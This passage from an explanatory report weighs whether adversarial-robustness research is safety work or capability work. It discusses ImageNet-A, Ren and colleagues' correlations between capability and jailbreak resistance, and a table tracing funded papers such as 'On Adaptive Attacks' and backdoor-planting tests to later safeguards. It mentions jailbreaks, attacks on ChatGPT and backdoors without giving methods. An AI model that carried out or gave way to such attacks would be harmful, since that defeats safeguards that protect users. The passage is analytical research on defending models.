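ImageNet-A is nearly a second measure of ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and Steven Basart were criticising their own benchmark, which they had helped to create with co-authors including Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. The paper on cheaper training shows how a capability gain can be mistaken for a gain in robustness. Li and colleagues report ImageNet-A results under the heading of robustness, and their best model scores 85.9%, compared with 69.4% for OpenCLIP's, although they did nothing specifically to make their model safer. They did not present this as progress in safety, but someone else could have.

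The capabilities criticism therefore applies most to research on natural distribution shift, the kind of robustness that seems closest to everyday use. This fits the 2020 finding by Rohan Taori and colleagues that larger and more varied training data, which developers want anyway, helped most there. Small changes to pixels, which critics dismiss as artificial, appear to be a separate problem that greater capability does not solve. The negative figure comes from 63 models, all adversarially trained, and agrees with the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar described in 2018.

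A low correlation with capability does not make a safety test worthwhile, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test of whether a chatbot can avoid the letter q might also correlate weakly with capability, but it would not merit safety funding. The method can show that a safety test is redundant, but deciding whether a distinct problem is important still requires the kind of argument that the researchers distrust.

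The jailbreak figures are also less certain than they look. With 26 models, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 20% in either direction, so the true correlation behind the measured −28.4% could easily be zero. Weak models may resist some jailbreaks because they cannot give a competent harmful answer, which would make capable models look less safe by comparison. The models also date from 2024 or before, and developers have since had reason to train their best models hardest against jailbreaks, which could turn the correlation positive. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

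Researchers also disagree about what "safety" should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts work on adversarial robustness as safety research and proposes to judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. On that view, a driver whose car reads a stop sign correctly is safer, whether the improvement came from a special defence or a generally better model. Ren and colleagues would reply that general improvement also makes models more dangerous. In their data, models that were more capable overall also knew much more that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Their narrower test is more useful to a funder concerned with catastrophe, since companies will pay for general improvement anyway.

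### From papers to safeguards

| Work | Sponsors named | Later use that can be traced | Safeguard or test it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Adaptive Attacks* | Open Philanthropy and public funders | Methods reused to test other defences | Attacking a model before its release |
| *An Inverse Scaling Law* | Open Philanthropy and Google | — | None |
| *Increasing Confidence* | German public funders | — | Planting backdoors to test safety training |
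| *Robust CLIP* | — | Follow-up papers in 2025 | Protecting chatbots that read pictures |

(A dash means that the entry is unconfirmed.)

Every confirmed use in the table is in other research. None of these papers has a confirmed link to a safeguard in a commercial AI system, and companies seldom publish enough about their safeguards for outsiders to trace one. The most direct connection between a grantee and commercial products is Kolter's company, Gray Swan, but that connection is through Kolter himself and does not show which research the grant paid for.

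*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) uses the same main method, adversarial training, as Mądry's work on images. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the project, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, paid for it. Contractors spent months writing and labelling adversarial examples. People chiefly worried about catastrophe chose adversarial training for themselves, which is good evidence that the idea matters for safety. The shared method is not evidence, however, that the university grants produced the result.

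The grantees' clearly influential work often predates their grants. Latent adversarial training adapts Mądry's 2017 formula, and Kolter's explanation of his attack on ChatGPT relies on an idea from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), for which Mądry's group thanked NSF and several companies. Open Philanthropy could see in 2021 that these researchers had produced ideas of lasting value, which was a sensible reason to support them, but its grants did not fund those earlier ideas.
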